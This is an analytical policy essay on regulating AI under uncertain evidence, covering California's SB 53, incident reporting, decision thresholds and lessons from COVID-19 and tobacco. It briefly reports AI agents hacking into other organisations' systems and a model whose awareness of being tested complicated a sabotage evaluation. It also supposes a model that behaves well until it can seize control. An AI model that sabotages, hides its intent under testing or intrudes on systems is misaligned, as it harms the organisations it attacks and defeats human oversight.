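California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, is one of the first attempts at this approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

California requires developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before they release a new frontier model, according to Brookings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* adds that every three months developers must send the state an assessment of the risks from models they use internally. These internal assessments matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. But the law firm Sidley notes that internal assessments and incident reports are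 exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers may never see them.

SB 53 also requires companies to publish the capability levels at which they consider a model potentially catastrophic, along with their safeguards. Such commitments work best when companies make them before seeing the test results, which can prevent a later argument about whether to act. But companies choose their own thresholds, and it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed one, as with Anthropic's early warning threshold.

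Outside evaluators can provide a second opinion. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a preview of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would sabotage safety research, although *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) says the model's awareness of being tested complicated the results. One new California law sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and another creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Outsiders can also forecast misbehaviour without a company's private records. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chatbot conversations gave weaker but still useful forecasts.

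Incident reporting was the first part of SB 53 to fail. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. But the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

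SB 53's reporting rule partly requires that harm has already occurred, the kind of requirement Casper and colleagues warn against. A state that receives reports only of injuries can't count the near misses that come before them. Britain's testing rules had a similar flaw, and they missed local spread of COVID-19 in February 2020.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that the state's attorney general also subpoenaed the company for details of its models' security and risks. Officials can get more information through a subpoena than from a routine report, but only once an incident is known.

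### The case for waiting

Many people think governments should see better evidence of harm before they restrict AI. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. He thought the discussion still relied on "research questions and hypotheticals". In the same year, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

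Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, many of them academics, argued more narrowly that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

These advocates have a good point about timing. A law passed in 2024 might have required companies to run the best safety tests of that year, and many such tests now reveal little because models score too high on them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and that it is therefore better to start with mandatory transparency. Marginal risk is also the right thing to ask about. If a terrorist could get the same instructions from a library, banning the model that provides them would achieve little.

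Casper and colleagues object that the Bommasani group's proposals for further research are too vague to act on, and that the group's article did not disclose five members' ties to companies. One of the five was a vice president of AI research at Meta. Readers should know about such ties, but the argument may still be sound. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also support incident reporting and evaluation, though they don't say what regulators should do about either.

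California has come close to testing the policy of waiting. After the 2024 veto it adopted a narrower law, and when models began breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026, it could design new rules around real events. Waiting has done little harm so far, because those incidents caused little damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, still thinks the state should have adopted the original one. The state was also somewhat lucky that OpenAI disclosed incidents the law didn't require it to report.

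In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended going much further, with mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. It also wants the authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This has not yet caused any harm, so Casado's standard would probably rule out a cap for now. Newsom's own 2024 standard might allow one if METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research counts as empirical evidence.

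## Do reasoning errors cost more when evidence arrives slowly?

California could safely wait for evidence because the incidents of 2026 did little damage. A government that waits for evidence of a larger danger is betting that the evidence will arrive before the point of no return and that officials will interpret it correctly. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how timing and interpretation interact.

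Suppose that a danger is real. A decision-maker starts by giving it a probability of 1% and will act at 50%. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds. On a logarithmic scale the multiplications become additions, so evidence simply adds up:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

At a probability of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 and the log-odds are −4.6. At 50%, the odds are even and the log-odds are 0, so the decision-maker needs 4.6 units of evidence to move from 1% to 50%. A smoke alarm that triples the odds of fire provides ln 3, or about 1.1 units, so four such alarms are not quite enough.

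If *r* units of evidence arrive per week or per year, a careful reasoner reaches 50% after 4.6/*r* weeks or years. Someone who credits only a fraction *k* of the evidence takes 4.6/(*kr*) to get there.

| | Fast crisis | Slow crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence rate | 1.15 units a week | 1.53 units a year |
| Effect of one week's evidence | Multiplies the odds by 3.2 | Multiplies the odds by 1.03 |
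| Time to reach 50%, careful reasoner | 4 weeks | 3 years |
| Time to reach 50%, with *k* = ½ | 8 weeks | 6 years |

The same mistake doubles the waiting time in both crises, but it costs four weeks in one and three years in the other.

Real evidence doesn't all point the same way, so the evidence rate must be an average. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of statistical methods for detecting a change quickly, uses the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per observation, which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In a fire, the smoke alarm sounds 90% of the time, adding 1.1 units, and stays silent 10% of the time, subtracting 1.9. The average is about 0.8 units, so the decision-maker needs about six independent alarms. When the cause is only toast, the average is about −1.0. Evidence therefore tends to lower the probability of a danger that isn't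 real, and someone who counts only half of it will also be slow to calm down.

### Do people really discount evidence by half?

*Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), a chapter first published in 1968, describes experiments in which people needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one should have changed them. These results suggest a *k* between 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.2, recognising the slow crisis would take 15 years.

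But people don't discount all evidence equally. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had already found that people discounted evidence less as each piece became weaker. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that this bias can reverse. They told 500 people that two possibilities were equally likely and then gave them a signal that pointed to the right one with a known probability. People gave too little weight to signals that were right at least two-thirds of the time and too much to signals right less than 60% of the time, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed a similar pattern, moving too much when the outcome was still far off.

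In the slow crisis, a week's evidence is worth only 0.03 units. The formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their results implies that people would count it as 0.06. If every week's news pointed the same way, they would recognise the danger in about 18 months, sooner than the careful reasoner. In practice the news would be mixed, and people who overreact to alarming reports would overreact to reassuring ones too, so their opinions would swing back and forth. The experiments also showed that people give too little weight to the number of signals, which is a serious fault when the evidence consists of many small items.

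Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell which mistake someone made. Cotra soon decided that her January forecast of AI time horizons had been much too cautious. But her 20th and 80th percentiles for the end of 2026 were 15 and 40 hours, and METR's November figure of 27 hours was well within that range.

A *k* of one half is therefore best treated as one plausible kind of error, the kind that makes governments late.

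### Adding a point of no return

In the slow crisis, the careful reasoner acts after three years, and the one who counts only half the evidence acts after six. How much the delay matters depends on when it becomes too late to act.

| Point of no return | Careful reasoner | With *k* = ½ | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Too late | Too late | None |
| 5 years | In time | Too late | Decisive |
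| 10 years | In time | In time | Three years' delay |

Nobody knows when the point of no return will come, so suppose it is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. The chance that the error is decisive is then the chance that this point comes after the careful reasoner acts but before the other one does.

| Time the careful reasoner needs | Careful reasoner acts in time | With *k* = ½, acts in time | Error is decisive |
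|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 99% | 98% | Under 1% |
| 3 years | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| 5 years | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 years | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 12 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reading evidence well matters most when evidence arrives at an intermediate rate. Poor reasoners still act in time when evidence is abundant, and nobody does when there is almost none. People who disagree about whether thin evidence makes good judgement essential or useless can therefore both be right, if they are describing different rates of evidence.

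Only the product of *k* and *r* affects the poor reasoner's timing, so doubling the evidence helps as much as reading it twice as well. More evidence can also make careful reasoning more valuable. In the last row of the table, better reasoning achieves nothing alone, but if better monitoring also doubled the evidence rate, the careful reasoner would need six years and would act in time 40% of the time. The poor reasoner would still need 12 years and be too late.

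### How much the danger grows in the meantime

The harm from a delay depends on how much the danger grows during it, so three extra years are not necessarily much worse than four extra weeks. If an epidemic doubles every three days, which is near the fast end of the British estimates for March 2020, infections double about nine times in four weeks and grow about 650-fold. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured for AI time horizons, the time horizon doubles ten times in three years and grows about 1,000-fold. Slow evidence alone does not make errors more harmful, because a slower danger leaves more time to correct them.

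The comparison also depends on how fast time horizons double. If they went back to doubling every six or seven months, as they did over the longer run, they would double only five or six times in three years, and the same error would allow less growth than in the epidemic.

However, time horizons do not measure danger. If 650 times as many people catch a virus, roughly 650 times as many die, as long as hospitals have room and there are still people left to infect. No such rule connects time horizons to harm. METR (2026) warns, in a note on the limits of its measurements, that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate. A model's horizon also depends on the kind of work. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks.

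The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ten more doublings of the time horizon might take AI past the point where it could cause a catastrophe, or might leave it well short of it.

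The model so far has used a constant evidence rate, which overstates the delay in an epidemic. More infections mean more hospital patients and deaths, so the evidence grows with the danger. If the two double together, someone who credits only half the evidence must wait until the total is twice as large. That takes at most one more doubling time, or three days, compared with four weeks at a constant rate.

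The same would be true of AI if the frequency of alarming incidents grew as fast as capabilities. The poor reasoner would then be at most 3.6 months late. Reports of AI-assisted hacking may roughly follow this pattern. But if a model behaved well until it was strong enough to seize control, the danger would grow without producing more evidence, and the poor reasoner would be the full three years late.

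### Acting on a 1% chance

A decision-maker who waits for a probability of 50% usually waits too long. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain a better rule for people who use weather forecasts. Suppose that acting costs *C* and is sure to avert a harm *H*. Waiting then costs *pH* on average, where *p* is the probability of the danger, so acting is better when

*p* > *C* / *H*.

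The action threshold is the cost of acting divided by the harm from being unprepared. If evacuating a city costs a tenth of what the city would lose in a hurricane if it were unprepared, the governor should evacuate when the chance of the hurricane exceeds 10%. *The threshold model revisited* describes a similar rule for doctors treating a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. A threshold of 50% is correct only if the harm is exactly twice the cost of acting.

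Here is how the threshold changes the waiting time in the slow crisis, for people who start at 1%.

| Harm as a multiple of the cost of acting | Action threshold | Careful reasoner acts after | With *k* = ½, acts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3 years | 6 years |
| 10 | 10% | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 50 | 2% | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Acts at once | Acts at once |

A lower threshold also changes which deadlines the error causes someone to miss. At a threshold of 10%, both people would meet a five-year deadline, but only the careful one would meet a two-year deadline.

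If the harm is a thousand times the cost of the measure, the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.1%, and a 1% belief is already ten times that. Neither person needs new evidence, so it doesn't matter how well they would have read it, but their other judgements do. Someone who started at 0.01% would wait for 2.3 units of evidence, which take 18 months to arrive in the slow crisis. Someone who started at 1% but thought the measure had only a one in ten chance of working would have a threshold of 1% too, and so no clear reason to act or to wait. People can therefore make serious reasoning errors about a danger even when no new evidence arrives, by misjudging the starting probability, the stakes or the remedy.

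### Alexander on the pandemic

In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to COVID-19. He thought the pandemic had been very hard to predict. On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, which it did. The American stock market had reached a record high eight days earlier. Alexander blamed journalists and experts for treating the pandemic as a new idea that needed proof, and for telling people not to worry until the proof came, rather than for failing to predict it. He argued that if they had asked for a probability and heard 10% or 20%, they should have concluded that quarantines and social distancing were worthwhile.

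Alexander supported the distinction between believing and acting with a survey he had run on an internet forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many regular users had paid to have their brains frozen after death, in the hope that a future civilisation would revive them. They gave this a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in being frozen gave it 15%. Alexander concluded that the groups differed in how they acted on a small probability. They might also have differed in how much they wanted to be revived or how much money they had.

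In UnHerd, a forecaster named Liptay similarly advised governments to prepare for the 95% outcome rather than the 50% one. The article compared the risk to Russian roulette, which people refuse to play even though they would survive 83% of the time.

Alexander was right that demanding proof was a mistake, but his examples don't show that the right measures were obvious. The superforecasters' 3% was a forecast about the number of cases within a month, so someone could have accepted it and still thought a disaster by the summer was much more likely. The cost of acting matters just as much. Buying protective equipment and testing hospital patients cost little, so even a 3% chance of a disaster justified them in February. Long restrictions were far more expensive. If Wood and his co-authors are right that the British measures cost over ten times what the health service would normally pay for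 the years of life saved, those measures would not have been worth their cost by that standard even if the disaster had been certain.

### Does this justify acting on any imagined catastrophe?

Alexander praised the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare for COVID-19 in February 2020. In 2014 she had given a similar warning about Ebola, citing an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because her point was that Ebola might become a disaster, and because warnings like hers may have helped to contain it. The second reason is too convenient, since anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can give it.

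An obvious objection to her case is that it seems to let anyone who can imagine a large enough catastrophe demand action against it. If a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as prevention costs, the threshold for acting is a probability of one in a million, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion danger.

Part of the answer is that actions can also cause catastrophes. Suppose that acting has a probability *q* of bringing about an equally bad outcome, for example because a cautious company stops work and a reckless rival takes the lead. Acting is then better only when

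*p* > *C* / *H* + *q*.

As the imagined harm grows, *C*/*H* shrinks towards zero but *q* stays the same. If *q* is 0.5%, no catastrophe is large enough to justify acting on a probability of 0.1%. Advocates of action then need evidence that the danger is more likely than the harm their remedy might do.

False alarms waste effort and also make people stop listening. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* calculates how many false alarms villagers should tolerate. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, an alarm costs them $60, while a wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings may be false. The villagers stopped listening to him after about two false alarms for every real wolf, far fewer than they should have tolerated.

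A forecaster can try to keep people's trust by warning them less often. Roulston and Smith assumed that people obey warnings more reliably when the forecaster sets a higher probability threshold for issuing them. With precautions that cost 1% of the possible loss, the best threshold could then rise from 1% to about 30%. Raising the threshold reduced the expected cost most when the public was fairly tolerant of false alarms and high-probability forecasts were common. For rare events and an intolerant public, it reduced the expected cost by less than 5%, because forecasts were rarely certain enough to persuade such people. This result counts against trying to protect one's credibility on AI by warning only when nearly sure.

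Measures that are hard to reverse also need a higher probability of catastrophe to justify them. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. A permanent ban would do 30 units of harm and certainly prevent the catastrophe, while a one-year restriction would do 1 unit and reduce the expected harm by a tenth. The ban is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 3%, and the restriction if it is above 1%. Someone who puts the probability at 2% should support the restriction and oppose the ban, then look at the evidence again after a year.

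This assumes that the restriction will end and that the year will bring some evidence. In the slow crisis, a year's evidence raises a probability of 2% to nearly 9% if the danger is real, so keeping the choice open is valuable. If the evidence rate were close to zero, the decision-maker would face the same choice a year later knowing little more. People who want to postpone an irreversible policy until they know more therefore need some reason to expect to learn something in time.

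### When a little evidence is worth nothing

In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why. Each action is best over a range of beliefs. If a person's belief is well inside one of those ranges, weak evidence won't move it out, so they will act as they would have without it.

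In the slow crisis, for example, a month's evidence amounts to 0.13 units and raises a probability of 1% to about 1.1%. This would not change the decision of someone whose threshold for acting is 50%, or of someone whose threshold is 0.1% and who should already be acting. The second person would have a reason to stop only if news lowered the probability tenfold.

But thirty-six such months are enough to change the decision. So if information is ever useful, its value per unit must rise over some range. Chade and Schlee (2000) note in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that people in this position won't buy information in small quantities. A government that judged each monthly report on AI incidents by whether it changed policy would cancel the reports long before it had enough of them to justify a change.

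The theorem can fail when two actions are equally good to begin with, because then even slight evidence can change the decision. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives a related result for forecasts, which are most valuable to users whose threshold for acting equals the base rate. A minister who puts the danger from AI at 1% and would act at 1% should pay for evidence that would be useless to a colleague who is already certain that the danger is real or that it isn't.

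The theorem also depends on how people measure the amount of information, as Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged. Whitmeyer shows that even the first small amount has some value if decision-makers can choose the most useful evidence of that amount, but that it is almost always worthless if they get the least useful evidence.

A test that rarely finds anything can still be useful if what it finds is conclusive. Suppose that an AI system has a 1% chance of being dangerous, that a catastrophe would cost 100 and that preventing it would cost 50. A test detects one in ten dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. It will find something only once in 1,000 tries, and a clean result lowers the probability of danger only from 1% to 0.9%. But each discovery saves 50, so the test is worth 0.05 on average. A test half as sensitive would be worth half as much. An evaluator who can pay for only one test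 should therefore look for something that would change the decision, such as proof of sabotage, rather than buy another benchmark score that could only raise the probability from 1% to 1.1%.

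## What do slow responses to clear evidence imply for AI?

Proof that an AI system had sabotaged its developer would be useful only if somebody acted on it. Governments have sometimes had good evidence of a danger, understood it, and still acted late. If that usually happens, weak will or conflicting interests caused most of the harm in past crises, and ministers who weighed evidence better wouldn't have prevented much of it. The same could be true of harm from AI.

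### Six weeks in the autumn of 2020

Britain's second wave of COVID-19 is probably the best example of a slow response to clear evidence. In March 2020 the government's advisers had badly underestimated how far the virus had spread, but by September they could see it far more clearly. In *Module 2 Report*, the chair of the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, the retired judge Heather Hallett, says that data flows were "much improved", that the country could test far more people, and that all four UK governments had ample warning of a rise in infections. She calls their failure to act in time "inexcusable".

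SAGE wanted a "circuit breaker", a short, strict lockdown to interrupt the spread of the virus. It warned that without urgent action the country faced a "very large epidemic with catastrophic consequences", according to The Week's *Revealed*. Prime Minister Boris Johnson had instead introduced the "rule of six", a limit on the size of social gatherings.

Before deciding on the circuit breaker, Johnson looked for people who disagreed, as a careful reasoner should. On 20 September he questioned a group of scientists by video. John Edmunds told him that the response had to be fast and large. Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, both of Oxford, were there to argue against the conventional view, and Anders Tegnell to describe Sweden's approach. Johnson (2023), in *Written Statement of Boris Johnson*, recalls that the dissenters, when pressed, seemed to agree with SAGE, and that the meeting gave him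 "further confidence in the scientific advice". They may have agreed less than he thought, since Gupta emailed officials the next day to say she had not been able to respond to Edmunds. Still, by his own account, Johnson tested the advice and found it sound, but didn't take it because he wanted to give the rule of six a chance to work.

That was defensible for a week or two, because the rule had been in force for only six days, too short for hospital admissions to show its effect. But SAGE had warned that the rule was unlikely to be effective, and the government had a month of further data before Johnson announced a second lockdown on 31 October. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, this was six weeks after scientists first advised new restrictions. An epidemic that doubles every two weeks grows eightfold in that time.

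The Inquiry blames much of the delay on Johnson's habit of changing his mind. In late August Simon Case, a senior official, complained that the prime minister "changes strategic direction every day". On the morning of 18 September Case reported that Johnson was becoming more open to the circuit breaker, but by the evening Johnson wanted to "double down" on the existing strategy. More evidence would not obviously have helped, because his position could change within a day.

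### Was it only a failure of will?

Johnson had good evidence about the virus, but much less about the choice he faced. In its minutes of 21 September, SAGE told policymakers to consider the economic effects alongside its advice. That analysis was still under way, as the Treasury's chief economist, Clare Lombardelli, later discussed with a UK parliamentary committee. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on how government works, told the Inquiry that the health department arguably gave too little weight to the damage lockdowns did, while the Treasury arguably failed to see that a thriving economy depended on controlling the virus. Nobody combined the two views well, so Johnson often faced what looked like a choice between health and the economy.

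The Inquiry thinks this was a mistake, because early, strict measures could have reduced the need for later ones and so limited the economic harm too. If so, Johnson agonised over a trade-off that partly didn't exist, which is an epistemic failure. The government also never said how many infections it would tolerate. It aimed to keep the reproduction number below 1, which Angela McLean, one of its scientific advisers, called "only half a strategy". Even excellent data on rising infections can't show when to act if nobody has decided what level is too high.

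The case for a circuit breaker was less certain than the case that infections were rising. The Inquiry says only that a circuit breaker might "conceivably" have avoided the second lockdown. Wales tried a two-week one, and had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four UK nations from August to December. The Inquiry thinks Wales acted too late and relaxed too soon. The Welsh government received clear advice on 5 October, asked for modelling on 11 October and began the restrictions on 23 October, according to the Inquiry's account of the second wave, which the local blogger Owl (2025) reproduced in *Covid Inquiry*.

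In Northern Ireland, ministers chose a four-week intervention after hearing that six weeks were necessary. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. The UK's four governments faced the same virus with much the same scientific knowledge, so differences in evidence can't easily explain why Scotland moved faster. But infection levels and geography differed, and a quick decision can come from better judgement as well as stronger will.

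### The Delta variant

In 2021 the same prime minister handled a similar problem better. His government's plan for leaving the third lockdown set four tests for each step, including whether new variants had changed the risk. When the Delta variant spread that spring, scientists advised a delay, and England postponed its final step from 21 June to 19 July. The other three governments also delayed their plans. By then the UK government had a taskforce that combined health, economic and social evidence, and the Inquiry says this improved decisions.

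Johnson had less room to change his mind in 2021 than in 2020, because he had committed himself to the tests before he saw the data. His character was the same in both years, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the trouble in 2020.

But his incentives had also improved. More people were vaccinated with each week of delay, so ministers could see what they gained by waiting and roughly when the wait would end. Hallett says the vaccines made the task "considerably easier". Leaving restrictions in place for another month is also easier than shutting the pubs again. The Delta decision is some evidence that better procedures help, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the procedures.

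The governments had also learned less than the Delta decision suggests. Advisers had repeatedly identified a variant that could escape immunity as the biggest strategic risk, yet no government had a detailed plan for one when Omicron arrived. Omicron infected an estimated 5 million people in the UK at its peak, and more than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concludes that a variant as severe as the earlier ones would have been disastrous. Ministers had learned to respond once data showed a variant spreading, but not to prepare for one when they had only warnings. Most of the evidence on catastrophic AI risk also consists of warnings about something that has not yet happened.

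### Preparing for the next pandemic

Few dangers have better evidence behind them than another pandemic. Almost every adult remembers the last one, and the historical record implies roughly a 4% chance of a new one each year. Governments still have not prepared thoroughly, which suggests that good evidence is not enough.

Governments have done some of the work of preparing for another pandemic. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the first Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty. Stronger international health regulations came into force that September, according to DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile*. But countries can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic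 Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the target as May 2027, more than seven years after the first lockdowns. The UK Government (2026) published its response to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report in March 2026, six years after Britain's first lockdown.

In February 2026, WHO asked whether the world was better prepared and answered "yes and no". *A World on the Edge* (2026), from GPMB, an independent board that monitors preparedness, is more pessimistic, finding that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and damaging and that countries are less able to recover from them. In GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the board's co-chair, Joy Phumaphi, calls preparedness "a test of political leadership" as well as a technical challenge.

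She is probably right. The annex is a bargain in which some countries hand over samples and genetic data and others provide vaccines, and more evidence about viruses won't settle who should get what. Ministers also have little personal reason to hurry. If the chance of a pandemic starting is 4% a year, a minister with a four-year term has about an 85% chance (0.96⁴) of leaving office before the next one begins. A successor will probably get the benefit of any preparation the minister pays for, so a minister can reason well about pandemics and still spend the money on something else.

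### Tobacco

Cigarettes harm people far more slowly than a virus does. Smokers usually develop lung cancer decades after they start, so cigarette sales could rise for a generation before deaths from it did. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 similar patients who did not. Only 2 of the men with cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. The US surgeon general concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration did not gain authority over tobacco products until 2009, 59 years after Doll and Hill's study.

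The tobacco companies had a great deal of money at stake, and they protected it both by spending on politicians and by influencing what people believed. In 1954 they announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would fund research into whether smoking was harmful, as though the question were still open. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described the strategy bluntly, writing in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Casper and colleagues describe a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to wait for firmer evidence. He was repeating the argument the industry most wanted legislators to accept.

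The tobacco companies' strategy would have failed if people had weighed the evidence well. In terms of the earlier model of a slow crisis, the companies spent decades lowering *k*, the fraction of the evidence that decision-makers credit.

So it makes little sense to ask what share of the delay was due to interests and what share to bad reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law came 40 years after good evidence existed, but would have come after 15 if the companies had not run their campaign, or if legislators had seen through it. Removing either cause saves 25 years, so adding the two savings gives 50 years out of a delay of 40. It is also a mistake to credit all 25 years to the companies' interests and conclude that better reasoning would have saved nothing, since it would have saved the same 25 years.

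*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, draws on histories like this one. Using case studies from consumer products and energy, it recommends that governments use companies' expertise but verify their safety claims independently. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators. These measures would improve the evidence, and they would leave companies less to gain from spreading doubt because outsiders could check their claims.

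Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence, along with harms that have already occurred. When a product takes decades to make people ill, a government that counts only observed harm is in effect waiting for a generation of people to be harmed before it acts.

The comparison between AI companies and tobacco companies is imperfect, since OpenAI asked California for a stronger law, which cigarette makers did not do in the 1960s. But AI companies hold most of the evidence about their models and profit from selling them, so they have the means and some of the motive to encourage doubt.

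### From past delays to AI

The argument that better reasoning matters little for AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Past governments were slow mostly for reasons other than poor evidence or poor reasoning.
2. The people who make decisions about AI face similar incentives.
3. Better reasoning about AI would therefore help little.

The claim about past governments is weaker across five delays than it seems from the autumn of 2020 alone. The five are the American credit boom before 2008, Britain's first and second waves of COVID-19, tobacco, and pandemic preparation since COVID-19. In the credit boom and the first wave, people mostly failed to gather the evidence or put it together. In the second wave and in pandemic preparation, the main obstacles seem to lie elsewhere. Tobacco belongs in both groups. The second group therefore has only two or three of the five cases, too few to justify "mostly".

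Even if three of the five delays had mainly non-epistemic causes, that would be weak evidence about crises in general. If the five were a random sample, the true share of such delays could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, at the 95% confidence level. But they aren't a random sample. Three concern one virus, two of those concern one prime minister, and all five were chosen because the response was slow. A government that acts promptly on good evidence tends to prevent the disaster, and then nobody holds an inquiry. A list of prompt responses might include the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer and the Delta decision.

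The classification is also uncertain, because inquiries judge decisions after the outcomes are known, when advice that proved right looks clearer than it did at the time. A reader who considers Johnson's faith in the rule of six an honest misjudgement would move the second wave into the other category, which would change the share by a fifth.

The second wave is enough to refute the claim that good data and sound advice guarantee a timely response. But a handful of cases is too few to estimate how often decision-makers will respond late to AI risks.

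### An outcome that nobody wants

Lukas Finnveden, who researches the effects of advanced AI, challenges the second premise, that people deciding about AI face similar incentives. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". The vast majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over, he says, but many underestimate the chance that it will. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that chance, his estimate of the probability of a takeover would more than halve. Beliefs are well calibrated if things that people consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

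The comparison with tobacco helps his case. Tobacco executives could deny the danger and grow rich while their customers got cancer. If an AI company loses control of a powerful system, its head is harmed along with everyone else, including the company's investors and the government that declined to regulate it. An executive who believes in that danger has much less reason to ignore or deny it. This argument is weaker for misuse. If a terrorist uses a model to build a weapon, most of the victims will have no connection with the company, so its position is closer to a cigarette maker's.

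However, people can dislike an outcome and still accept some risk of it. Suppose the head of a company would accept up to a 5% risk of catastrophe for great wealth or a cure for cancer. That person will carry on whether they think the risk is 0.1% or 4%, so correcting their belief won't change their decision unless the true figure is above 5%. Most people exposed to the risk would get a much smaller share of the rewards, and might have chosen a far lower limit.

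A stronger reply is that a company or country that stops alone may only give a rival the lead. In Tan's model of a race, fear of catastrophe doesn't make either side hold back if each expects the other to go ahead. Recent events fit this fairly well. Two months after the September calls for a slowdown, OpenAI released another flagship model. This is what one would expect from people who want everyone to slow down but don't want to do it alone, so it doesn't prove that anyone was insincere.

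Finnveden could answer that he is imagining well-calibrated beliefs on all sides, including among rivals and governments. Two governments that both understood the danger, and knew that the other did, would be much more likely to agree to stop. This is a good answer, but the pandemic shows that shared understanding may not be enough. No government wants another pandemic and hardly any doubts that one will come, yet they are still negotiating the annex. In autumn 2020, nobody in Downing Street wanted both more deaths and a longer lockdown, but according to the Inquiry they got both. That was also an unforced error, and the prime minister made it after satisfying himself that the scientists were right.

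His "more than halve" therefore looks somewhat optimistic as an estimate of what better beliefs would achieve. He offers it as a personal judgement, without showing a calculation. Suppose the risk of a takeover is 20%, and well-calibrated beliefs would cut it to 8% if people always acted on them. If competition or indecision cancelled half of that benefit, the risk would fall only to 14%. That reduction of six percentage points would still matter enormously.

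Finnveden also sees beliefs and interests as connected. He says that political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe today, and that these won't go away by themselves. One of his suggestions is to build early support for better ways of finding the truth, while people still expect the results to confirm their views, because they may oppose a method once they learn that it will contradict them. Johnson's four tests for leaving lockdown had a similar advantage, because his government adopted them before anyone knew that the Delta variant would keep one from being met.

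### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

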